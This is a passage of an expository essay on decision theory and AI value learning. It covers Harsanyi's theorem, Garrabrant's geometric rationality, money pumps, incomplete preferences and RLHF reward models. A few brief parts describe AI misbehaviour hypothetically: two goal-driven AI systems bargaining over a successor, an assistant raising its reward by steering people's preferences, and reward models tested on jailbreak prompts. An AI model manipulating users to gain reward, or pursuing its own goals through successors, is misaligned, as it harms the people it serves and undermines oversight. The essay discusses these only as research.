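The proof begins with two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility. Every member is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's expected utility therefore depends only on the list of its members' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between any two lotteries, each member's expected utility is halfway between its values for the two. The same is true of the group's expected utility, because the group also satisfies the axioms. A function of the list that always has this halfway property must be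 a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, plus a constant.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's scale is arbitrary, as it was for the holiday cities, so we could double all of one member's utilities and halve her weight without changing any decision. Harsanyi needed a separate argument for counting people equally, in which an impartial observer imagines having the same chance of being anyone in the group.

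Unanimity can also be a poor guide when people hold different beliefs. Suppose two men want to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. The expected value of fighting is 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1 for each of them. They both prefer to fight only because they disagree about who is the better shot, and the sum of their utilities will be −4 whoever wins.

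Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require a group to respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities of the outcomes. This condition is still enough to make the group's utility a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Mongin (2016) objects more broadly to deferring to people who share a preference but have different reasons for it, and calls such cases "spurious unanimity".

### One kidney and two patients

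The best-known objection to Harsanyi arises even when everyone agrees about probabilities. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients with an equal claim to it. Each patient's utility is 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. With equal weights, the sum is 1 whoever gets the kidney. If the hospital tosses a coin, each patient's expected utility is 1/2 and the sum is still 1, so on Harsanyi's theory the toss is no better than simply picking a patient.

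In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) thought the toss was better because it gives both patients a chance. He was willing to accept independence for an individual, who may care only about final results, but not for a society, which also cares about how it reaches them. Machina's mother makes the same judgement when she prefers tossing a coin to simply giving the treat to Abbie or to Ben. Bradley and Stefánsson note that people extend this judgement to indivisible goods in general.

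Part of the appeal of Diamond's objection may come from the practical benefits of lotteries. A patient who loses a coin toss has no reason to suspect the doctor of favouritism, and Harsanyi's sum of utilities can include the resentment that the toss prevents. The objection is a problem for Harsanyi only if the toss would still be better when nobody felt any resentment.

If it would, the conflict with independence is hard to avoid. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances are inconsistent with the axiom. Existing economic models of concern for others, such as James Andreoni and John Miller's (2002), don't capture this kind of fairness when economists extend them to lotteries using expected utility. A dislike of unequal results doesn't capture it either, because one patient ends up without a kidney whether or not the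 hospital tosses a coin.

### Multiplying utilities

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposes a rule he calls geometric rationality, which favours the coin toss. A group works out each member's expected utility from each lottery and ranks the lotteries by the geometric mean of these numbers. For two members who count equally, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities.

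If one patient gets the kidney with probability q, the product is q(1 − q). This is 0 if the hospital picks a patient outright and reaches its maximum of 1/4 with a fair coin. The rule averages each patient's utility over the outcomes before multiplying. If we instead multiplied the patients' utilities within each outcome and then took the average, the result would be 0 for every lottery, because one patient always gets nothing. That rule would satisfy independence, because it gives each outcome a number and averages the numbers.

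In Garrabrant's main example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, are choosing where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would much prefer to either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't, because Bob already benefits so much in the more likely case.

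Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following fit his description. Alice assigns 6 to Atlanta and 4 each to Boston and California. Bob assigns 2 to Atlanta, 5 to Boston and 10 to California.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Boston | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
| California (80%), otherwise Atlanta | 4.4 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 36.96 |
| California (80%), otherwise Boston | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

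Boston has a higher sum than Atlanta in both cases. Boston also has the higher product when there is no job, but Atlanta has the higher product when the two cities are alternatives to California. This violates independence, under which adding the same chance of California to both options can't reverse their order.

Whether the product rises depends on the percentage change in each person's expected utility. Without the job, choosing Atlanta over Boston raises Alice's expected utility by 50% and cuts Bob's by 60%. With a chance of the job, the same choice raises hers by 10% and cuts his by only about 7%, because most of his 9 points come from California. With these utilities, the couple switches from Boston to Atlanta when the chance of the offer passes 1/2.

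Multiplying utilities, unlike adding them, doesn't require the couple to compare Alice's units with Bob's. If we double all of Alice's utilities, every product doubles and the ranking stays the same. But the product depends on where each scale starts. If we add 10 to each of Alice's utilities, the last two products become 120.96 and 126, so the couple should go to Boston after all.

John Nash's theory of bargaining also maximizes a product, and it measures each person's gains from what that person would get if the talks failed. To use it, Alice and Bob would therefore have to agree on what each of them would get in that case.

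### Fitting the couple into the axioms

Some critics of Garrabrant's example think an ordinary utility function can represent the couple if the outcomes include whether Bob got the job offer. "Atlanta after Bob misses the job" can then have a higher utility than "Boston after Bob misses the job", even though Boston ranks higher when there was never a job. This approach is simple and would suit a couple who had decided to follow Alice's preference whenever Bob is unlucky.

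The new utility function doesn't always agree with the product, however. If Bob had only a 30% chance of the job and didn't get it, the product would favor Boston, whereas the new utility function would still favor Atlanta. The two would match only if the outcome recorded how likely the offer had been. But then, as with Nora's coin, the utilities of the prizes would no longer determine the value of a lottery.

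A defender of the axioms can also say that the couple cares about both cities and fair treatment. On Broome's view of outcomes, "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" may be a different outcome from "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him". *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* develops the related idea that chances can themselves be valuable. It uses this idea to explain why people prefer to allocate indivisible goods by lottery, and also to explain Ellsberg's paradox, in which people prefer to bet on a colour when they know how many balls of that colour are in an urn.

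Counting fairness as part of the outcome can conflict with Harsanyi's unanimity condition. Suppose the patients care only about who gets the kidney. Each is then indifferent between a patient getting it after a coin toss and the same patient getting it outright. A group that respects unanimity must be indifferent too, so it can't assign extra utility to the outcomes that follow a toss. It can value the toss only if at least one patient does, or if it sometimes departs from its members' unanimous view.

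A different reply is that Alice and Bob have a method of settling disputes but no joint preferences. People can have good reasons to use such a method, for example because it is easy to apply or gives nobody a motive to lie, even if it would look irrational for one person to choose that way. On this view, the couple is not a counterexample to the axioms, because the axioms are about preferences and the couple has no joint ones.

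But this reply also undermines Harsanyi's argument. If groups don't have preferences, their decisions have no obvious reason to satisfy the axioms, and the theorem can't show that a group ought to maximize a sum. Garrabrant also thinks a person can sensibly treat her own competing desires the way he treats Alice and Bob. Someone who denies that couples have preferences would have to explain why a person torn between two careers has them.

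Finally, Bob might pay Alice to accept Boston, which could leave both of them better off than the plan does. Garrabrant assumes that no payment would be enough for a decision this large. His example is much less convincing where payment is easy.

### Paying twice to stay in the same place

The standard defence of independence is that people who violate it will pay money and get nothing in return. Suppose Alice and Bob initially plan to go to California if the offer comes and to Boston otherwise. A broker charges a dollar for each change of plan, which is too little to affect their other preferences.

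1. Before they hear about the job, the broker offers to replace Boston with Atlanta in their plan. They prefer the new plan, so they pay a dollar.
2. The offer doesn't come, which leaves them with Atlanta.
3. The broker offers to replace Atlanta with Boston. With California gone, they compare the two cities by themselves, prefer Boston, and pay another dollar.

They have paid two dollars for Boston, which they would have got anyway. If the job had come through, they would have paid a dollar for California, which they would also have got anyway. They lose money either way, and philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

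The third step assumes that the couple ignores everything that can no longer happen. Decision theorists call this assumption consequentialism, but it is different from the moral theory of the same name. The economist Peter Hammond showed that it implies independence when combined with dynamic consistency, which requires a person to still want to carry out her plan when the time comes.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, uses the example of the mother and her treat to reject the assumption that a choice should depend only on what could still happen. The mother tosses the coin and Abbie wins. Ben points out that his mother said she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to Abbie, so she should toss again. Under the assumption, she would have to agree, and she would keep tossing for ever. Instead she tells Ben that he has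 had his chance.

Machina concludes that the money-pump argument begs the question, because its third step assumes that what might have happened doesn't affect the value of what does happen, which someone who violates independence denies. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) calls this objection "quite compelling". Economists who have tried weaker assumptions disagree about what dynamic consistency requires, with answers ranging from nothing at all to full expected utility. One intermediate result requires only betweenness, which the mother violates just as Nora did.

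### Keeping to a plan

Alice and Bob can avoid the loss without giving up their preferences. If they foresee that they will switch back to Boston, they can refuse the broker's first offer. This saves their money, but they can't have the plan they like best, because they don't trust themselves to follow it.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that they can do better by choosing the best plan at the start and carrying it out because it was their plan. He called this resolute choice. If they pay a dollar for Atlanta and then miss the job, they refuse the second trade and move to Atlanta, so they get what they wanted and paid for.

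Garrabrant describes the couple as updateless, meaning that they still choose according to the best overall policy after learning that some possibilities are closed. This goes further than keeping to a plan. Suppose Alice and Bob had accepted the job without discussing an alternative, and the employer then withdrew the offer. A resolute couple would have no plan to follow, but an updateless couple would work out what they would have agreed to beforehand and go to Atlanta.

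The couple satisfies the axioms again if it follows one such policy. Boston is worth 3 points more than Atlanta to Bob and 2 points less to Alice, so a weighted sum favours Atlanta only if her weight is more than 1.5 times his. The plan that maximizes the product also maximizes a sum in which each person's weight is one divided by that person's expected utility. With an 80% chance of the job, Alice's weight is 8.4/4.4 ≈ 1.9 times Bob's. With no job in prospect, it is 5/4 = 1.25 times his. If the couple keeps the weights it started with, its later choices maximize a single utility function. We see the violation of independence only when we compare couples who started with different prospects.

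Gustafsson (2022) defends every axiom of expected utility theory with money-pump arguments and devotes a chapter to rejecting resolute choice. A common objection to resolute choice is that, once the job has gone, the couple still has to choose between Atlanta and Boston. If they prefer Boston, being resolute means choosing the city they like less. If they now prefer Atlanta, their preferences depend on what might have happened, and they don't need the plan to choose it. Garrabrant accepts this second description and says the couple is happy to move to Atlanta.

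*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that the money pump fails whether people value a prospect for itself, including how it distributes chances, or only for its results. In the first case, we can't call them irrational just because the final results look wasteful. In the second, they have a reason to avoid waste, but they can do so by changing how they choose over time, without changing their preferences.

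This seems a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but real couples may find it hard to act on. Bob would be living in a city he rates at 2 because of a job he might have got but didn't. He would have good reason to reopen the discussion, and Alice couldn't show him the California in which he was happy. Unlike a personal resolution, which takes one person's willpower, a group's agreement depends on its unlucky members honouring it.

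### Committees that need everyone's consent

*On The Independence Axiom* treats the other three axioms as relatively uncontroversial, but completeness is also hard for a group to satisfy. Suppose Alice and Bob agree only that Alice should count for at least as much as Bob and at most twice as much. Boston is better if they count equally, and Atlanta is better if Alice counts double.

Danan describes two ways for such a group to proceed. One is to rank an option above another only when it scores higher under every permitted set of weights, which preserves independence but leaves Atlanta and Boston unranked. The other is to judge each option by its lowest score under any permitted set of weights, which gives a complete ranking but breaks independence. If the weights add up to 1, the lowest score is 4 for Atlanta and about 4.33 for Boston. A lottery with an 80% chance of Boston and a 20% chance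 of Atlanta scores 4.4 under both sets of weights, so it ranks above both cities.

A group can leave some options unranked against each other without becoming exploitable. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, compared such groups to a committee that changes course only if all its members agree. Every change it accepts benefits someone and harms nobody, so no series of trades can return it to its starting point with less money. He also showed that such a committee can represent any ranking of finitely many options that has gaps but no cycles. He thought financial markets worked this way, because traders accept exchanges that benefit them but never vote to redistribute their own wealth.

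Wentworth later changed his mind, after an argument with Nate Soares. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* recounts that argument. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell explain the new view with a pizza that they have to share. Someone occasionally offers them a different pizza in exchange for the one they have, and either of them can veto the trade.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
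|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. We can't treat these vetoes as indifference. If mushroom and anchovy had the same utility, and anchovy and pepperoni did too, then mushroom and pepperoni would also have the same utility, but both John and David prefer pepperoni.

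John and David can gain by each giving up a veto. Suppose with both vetoes they would have mushroom on 40% of evenings, anchovy on 30% and pepperoni on 30%. They sign a contract under which John sometimes lets mushroom become anchovy and David sometimes lets anchovy become pepperoni. They draw at random to decide who gives up which veto, and set the probabilities to keep anchovy at 30%. If mushroom falls to 30% and pepperoni rises to 40%, David's average utility rises from 1.9 to 2.0 and John's from 2.0 to 2.1.

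Wentworth and Lorell argue that a group will keep signing such contracts until its ranking has no gaps that matter and it maximizes a utility function. The original committee didn't lose anything to a clever trader, but it missed out on gains. They admit the argument is informal. They treat the members as farsighted when they sign the contract but shortsighted when they trade, and the argument may fail if the members have different beliefs about which offers will come.

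In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that these losses come from the veto rule, not from the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that can see that anchovy will lead to pepperoni can accept anchovy for that reason and still have no general preference between the two. If it can't see this, it will miss the pepperoni without knowing it, and so will have no reason to change its preferences. The question matters to Thornley because he hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

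His objection works better for a single agent than for a committee. John still has a reason to veto anchovy if he doubts that David will later allow pepperoni. A contract could remove that doubt, but contracts have limits. Two castaways who see a rescue boat with room for one can agree to toss a coin for the place, but the loser has little reason to keep his word.

If the parties can enforce the result, a single random draw may be enough for fairness. Wei Dai imagined two AI systems considering whether to build a joint successor, one with the goal of turning most of the universe into paperclips and the other into staples. A successor that maximized the sum of their utilities would pursue only the goal more likely to succeed. If paperclips had a 51% chance of success and staples 49%, the staple system would get nothing, so it would refuse. They could instead toss a coin and build a successor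 with the winner's goal, which would give each system about a 25% chance of achieving its goal. That successor would satisfy all the axioms, even though its makers preferred a lottery between two successors to building either one for certain.

### Other forms a mind could take

The argument about contracts suggests that groups, and perhaps minds with competing desires, will become utility maximizers as they grow more capable. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, questions this in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*. She uses "VNM agent" to mean something with a fixed utility function that always chooses the option with the highest expected utility. She guesses that this is one of several simple patterns that minds can imitate, and that each may reinforce itself for a time. People who think it rational to maximize expected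 utility get better at it, and the same may be true of people who admire some other pattern.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that the axioms don't describe any particular kind of mind, and that the test is roughly whether someone could exploit you. He said he may not know what he ultimately values, but he still won't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one straight back. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered that such arguments apply only to people who care exclusively about how the world ends up. Someone who enjoys the ride, or who cares about how she acts, can reasonably continue even after learning that she has paid to go in a circle. Another commenter noted that Gustafsson's money pumps assume that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which updateless agents reject.

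Salamon offers an economy as a possible example of a different pattern. Suppose a farmer fears a flood and spends half her savings on sandbags. If the flood never comes, she has less money left to influence what other people produce. The chance of a flood therefore changes what the economy produces even when there is no flood, much as the chance of a job in California changes where Alice and Bob go if there is no job. Economies still get better at producing things over time.

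She calls this only a "maybe-example" because she knows of no theory of how an economy would protect itself from armies, thieves or people who corrupt its central bank. But she also knows of no theory of how a utility maximizer would keep new goals from taking over parts of its own processor.

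## What a system that learns only from preferences can miss

Developers usually estimate a utility function for an AI system from what people choose or say they prefer, rather than writing one by hand, and then train the system to score well on the estimate. Researchers call this preference learning. If people follow norms like Ruth's, the estimate may fit their past choices well and still go wrong in a new situation, because different values can lead to the same choices.

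### Estimating rewards from choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a number to each step a person takes, and the utility of a whole course of action is usually the sum of these numbers. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for this in 2000. Most later versions allow for mistakes by using the Boltzmann model, which we tried on Sen's dinner guest. For a choice between two options a and b, it gives

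P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(a) − u(b)))).

If β (the person's reliability) is 0, she chooses between two options at random. If β is 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time when it is better by one point, and 95% of the time when it is better by three points.

A learner uses the formula in reverse, to infer preferences from choices. Suppose a villager eats rice on 75 days out of 100 and bread on the rest. The odds are 3 to 1, so β(u(rice) − u(bread)) is ln 3, or about 1.1. The data determine only this product, so she may have a mild preference and choose carefully (high β), or a strong preference and choose carelessly (low β). Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the distance between two outcomes by the lotteries a person would accept, whereas the Boltzmann model measures it by how often the person picks the worse one.

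The model assumes that each option has a utility for the chooser, that her mistakes are random, and that she makes fewer of them when more is at stake. But real mistakes are often systematic. In one experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If someone makes the same mistake every day, a system that allows only for random mistakes will treat it as a preference. The model also has trouble with a norm that she never breaks. No finite difference in utility makes her choice certain, so the best-fitting dislike of breaking the norm is infinite unless the developers penalize extreme values.

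Chatbot developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot produces two answers to a question, and a human rater picks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to score each answer. They choose the scores that make the raters' choices most probable under the formula, with β set to 1. Then they train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

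### Four explanations for an unused hook

Suppose an AI system orders equipment for a fishing village and has to learn what the 21 villagers value. A new hook would raise anyone's catch from 10 fish a week to 15, but for a whole season nobody buys one. If the villagers cared only about fish, with each fish worth one point and β equal to 1, a villager would refuse the hook less than 1% of the time. The system can therefore rule that out, but at least four explanations remain:

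- Dislike: the villagers find the hook cruel.
- Altruism: they think that even one hook might deplete the lake, and they don't want to hurt their neighbours.
- Fear: a warden fines anyone who uses the hook on the lake.
- Universalization: they know that the lake can sustain five hooks, but also that all 21 of them would like one.

These explanations differ in what the villagers believe as well as in what they value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

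Suppose that refusing the hook is worth 3 points more than using it under each of the four explanations. A villager would then refuse 95% of the time, whichever explanation is true. A system that starts by giving each explanation a probability of 25% will still do so after seeing a thousand refusals. It can tell the explanations apart only by seeing what a villager does when circumstances change. The table shows whether she would then use the hook.

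| What changes | Dislike | Altruism | Fear | Universalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She gets a pond of her own, where the warden has no say | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The warden leaves for a week | No | No | Yes | No |
| A survey shows everyone that the lake can sustain five hooks | No | Yes | No | No |
| All but two of her neighbours lose interest in the hook | No | No | No | Yes |

If she refuses the hook while the warden is away, the probability that she is acting out of fear falls from 25% to under 2%. But the system may have to act in a new situation before it has seen anyone choose there. Suppose the villagers are universalizers but the system has settled on a different explanation.

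If the system attributes the villagers' restraint to dislike of the hook, it may order each of them a net that catches as many fish, because nothing in its estimate counts against nets. The fish would then be gone by the end of the summer. If it attributes the restraint to fear of the warden, it may fish with the hook on everyone's behalf as soon as the warden leaves, with the same result. If it attributes the restraint to altruism, it may read the survey and tell each villager privately that one hook will do no harm. This would be true if only one villager followed the advice, but not if all 21 did.

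The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. If the villagers really dislike the hook but the system takes them for universalizers, it may order one for somebody whose neighbours have lost interest, and the hook will go unused.

De Font-Reaulx suggests that a learner could avoid some errors by inferring values from other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never seen the man react to one, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values. In his proposal, the value of an outcome o is

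V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's effects on other things the person values,

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake. If Miriam gets vaccinated to avoid the flu, for example, most of the vaccination's value to her comes from its effect on her chance of catching the flu. An ordinary utility function can rank being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but it can't represent that reason.

The formula would help the system recognize fear or altruism, since both concern the effects of using the hook, but it wouldn't help with universalization. A universalizer knows that her hook alone wouldn't affect the lake, so the second term contains only the extra fish. The formula can then explain her refusal only if r(o) is strongly negative, which amounts to saying that she dislikes the hook.

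### Answers that go to everyone

The system's private message to the villagers would fail because they would all receive it. Chatbots can cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose 10,000 people want to leave a coastal town before a storm, and each asks the same chatbot which road to take. The coast road takes 30 minutes, plus a minute for every hundred cars that use it. The inland road always takes an hour.

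A rater who compares two answers for one driver should prefer the coast road, which saves the driver half an hour. But if all 10,000 drivers get that answer, each journey takes 130 minutes. If the chatbot instead sends each driver along the coast with a probability of 15%, the average journey takes about 58 minutes, slightly less than if everyone went inland. The best policy is therefore a mixture, as it was at the two wells. As with the mother's coin toss, no scores for the two answers could rank the mixture above both.

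A rater usually sees one question and two answers. The comparison doesn't include how many other people will get the same answer, and that number doesn't vary between comparisons, so the reward model has no data to show that it matters. To universalize about the two roads, raters would need to know about traffic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that raters are often asked only how well each answer follows the user's instructions.

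A human adviser who recommends the coast road to one friend can reasonably ignore the other drivers, but a chatbot's way of answering a common question determines what many people hear, so it is closer to a policy in the sense used for Nora and Sam. Li (2026) makes a related point about institutions in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Preferences usually belong to individuals, but a hospital that uses an AI system also has professional norms, which differ between nurses and physicians. Pooling the two groups' preferences can hide that difference.

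### Separating values from mistakes

The four explanations of the unused hook all assume that the villagers act sensibly, given what they believe and value. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on this assumption. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to work out both R and p.

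Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because we can choose a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and found that this doesn't solve the problem. A villager who never uses the hook might want nothing and follow a fixed routine. She might instead get a point for whatever she does, or lose a point for it and always choose the worst option. These explanations are absurd, but they fit her behaviour perfectly and are about as short as possible, because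 they contain little more than a record of it. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases, which probably makes it longer.

Reversing both what a person wants and whether she acts on it also barely changes the length of the explanation. If a villager wants the lake to survive and usually acts sensibly, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting the lake to die and usually acting against her own wishes. A system that accepted the reversed explanation would empty the lake to satisfy the wish it had inferred. Watching her in all four situations in the table would distinguish dislike from fear, but not either explanation from its reversed version.

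Armstrong and Mindermann give several reasons to think that realistic explanations are more complex, but they don't prove it, and their results about simplicity depend on using a reasonable programming language. They note that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share what the paper calls normative assumptions about what counts as roughly rational or what someone is likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. They hope that a few such assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

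Researchers have since looked for suitable assumptions. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested resource rationality, the assumption that people make good use of their limited time, memory and attention. Forgetting to buy a hook fits this assumption, but reliably doing the opposite of what one wants doesn't. De Font-Reaulx instead uses what is already known about a person. If Ben has always hated anchovies, he probably misread the label.

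A learner's assumptions about rationality can also lead it to classify a norm as an error. If it assumes that people weigh only what their own acts cause, it must treat Ruth's refusal at the keen lake as either a dislike of the hook or a mistake, even though she might well refuse again after more thought.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

A learner may identify a goal correctly and still have no way to represent it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a sum of rewards for separate steps can't easily express a wish to keep a promise. Suppose a villager announces on Monday whether she will fish from the north or the south shore on Tuesday. Let a and b be the rewards for announcing north and south, and c and d the rewards for fishing from the north and south shores.

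| | Fishes north | Fishes south |
|---|---|---|
| Announces north | a + c | a + d |
| Announces south | b + c | b + d |

She keeps her word in the top left and bottom right cells. The totals in those two cells add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the totals in the two cells where she breaks it. So the two totals for keeping her word can't both be higher than the two for breaking it. If the description of Tuesday includes what she said on Monday, the reward function can give a point when what she does matches what she said, and the problem disappears.

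David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks have no reward function of this step-by-step kind. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues showed that the preferences that do have one are exactly those that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a further condition about delay. Preferences that violate independence, such as Alice and Bob's when they chose a city, therefore have no such reward function unless someone redescribes the outcomes.

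Promises are a fairly easy case for chatbots, because a reward model can score an answer together with the conversation that led to it, including any promise the chatbot made there. That conversation doesn't include what the chatbot is telling thousands of other users at the same time.

### Hidden context

Raters may also base their choices on facts that the developers don't record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such facts hidden context. In the paper's example, a company asks students which answers they like from its college advice chatbot. Most of the students come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. The company doesn't record who gave which rating, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

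Suppose 80% of the students are rich and lose 1 point by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 points. The average student gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the reward model scores the answer without it higher by ln 4, or about 1.4 points. If the poorer students gained only 2 points, the average student would lose 0.4, yet the comparisons would be the same. More data of this kind wouldn't help, because a comparison records which answer a student prefers but not how strongly she prefers it.

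Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that reward models trained in the standard way rank answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context works like random noise that affects every answer in the same way. In general the two can differ, even when a majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. The Borda rule also gives voters a reason to misstate their preferences, so raters who want to influence a chatbot may have the same incentive.

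Whether a universalizing norm permits an act can depend on how many people want to do it, and preference data may not record that number. In Levine and colleagues' main fishing experiment, 76% of participants approved of John's using the hook when nobody else wanted it, and 44% approved when everyone did. Suppose a developer collects equal numbers of judgments about the two stories without recording which story each participant read. Overall approval would be 60%, so a reward model trained on these judgments would rate using the hook as acceptable in both stories, although most participants rejected it when everyone wanted the hook.

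Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. They tested it on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half of the comparisons were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful, but the models weren't told which kind each comparison was. The researchers then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one on 25% of these prompts. The better of two new models did so on 13% when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their ranges, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was only 2 percentage points lower.

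The improvement seems to have come from the caution, since without it both new models did worse than the ordinary one, at about 31% and 32%. In the fishing example, a developer who saw a wide range of scores for the hook could tell that something unrecorded had affected the judgments, but not that it was the number of interested neighbours.

### The critique of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see such problems as symptoms of a wider approach that they call preferentism. They describe it as a cluster of four theses:

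- People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, and a utility function can represent these.
- Rational agents maximize expected utility, so we should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies her preferences as well as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it does the same for their combined preferences.

They claim that most methods assume at least two of the four, not that everyone in the field accepts them all. Their basic objection is that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. Two villagers may both prefer the old hook for different reasons, in which case their preferences will diverge when the warden leaves. A learner that keeps the preference and discards the reason can't predict which of them will change her mind.

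Most methods also treat preferences as fixed and independent of other people, but Ruth's preference about the hook is neither. A learned utility function also ranks options that the person may be unable to rank herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a rich one without political freedom. Li cites experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019) in which about half of the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

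Users' answers also depend on what a developer asks. Suppose users say whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write out copyrighted short stories. Most may say yes, but they may not think a chatbot should do it, all things considered. One copied story hardly hurts an author, so this looks like another case where asking "What if everybody did that?" could change someone's answer.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They mainly object to using learned preferences as the goal for general-purpose assistants, which work in many settings over long periods.

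A recent review suggests that the critique describes real practice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. The reviewers were looking for this pattern because they built on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' critique, but it is fairly easy to check whether a paper defines values. They also warn that researchers are replacing human raters with synthetic data and language models that act as judges, which could leave people fewer ways to contest a system's values.

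### What preferences can teach

Developers often say they collect preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful, truthful or harmless, and not whether they would enjoy receiving it. If developers told raters to prefer answers that would still be good if everyone who asked got them, the comparisons could reflect a universalizing norm, and developers wouldn't have to change how they train the reward model.

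Recording more of the context would also help. If the developer in the fishing example includes the number of people who want the hook, the reward model learns a conditional preference from the same judgments. If each approval counts as a vote for using the hook, the model scores using it about 1.2 points above refusing when nobody else is interested, and 0.2 points below when everyone is. This norm is weaker than Ruth's because many participants didn't universalize, but the reward model now scores a different act higher at each lake.

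Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that conditional preferences also carry a risk, because an assistant that tries to maximize its total reward across many contexts gains by steering people into those where reward is easier to get. The village's system, for example, could raise its score by persuading the neighbours that they don't want more fish. Limiting what a system can influence, or training it to optimize only within a given context, would reduce this risk.

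A reward model for a chatbot also doesn't have to learn the norm from nothing, unlike a learner that has seen only villagers and hooks. Developers usually build it from a language model trained on a vast amount of human writing, in which people often discuss fairness, free-riding and what would happen if everyone did something. A few thousand comparisons might therefore be enough to make the system apply an idea it can already represent.

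The evidence on how consistently language models apply such ideas is mixed. Mehdi Khamassi and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot could identify principles such as human dignity when asked directly, but failed in ambiguous situations that required an understanding of causes and intentions. Naama Rozen and colleagues (2024) found a coherent set of values only when they gave models a personality to adopt. Khan and colleagues (2025) found that surveys of models' cultural values gave unstable results, so some of the inconsistency may come from the tests. These studies tested older models, and newer ones may do better. A model that can explain a norm perfectly may still not act on it if its training rewards answers that break it.

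### Values as what the brain wants

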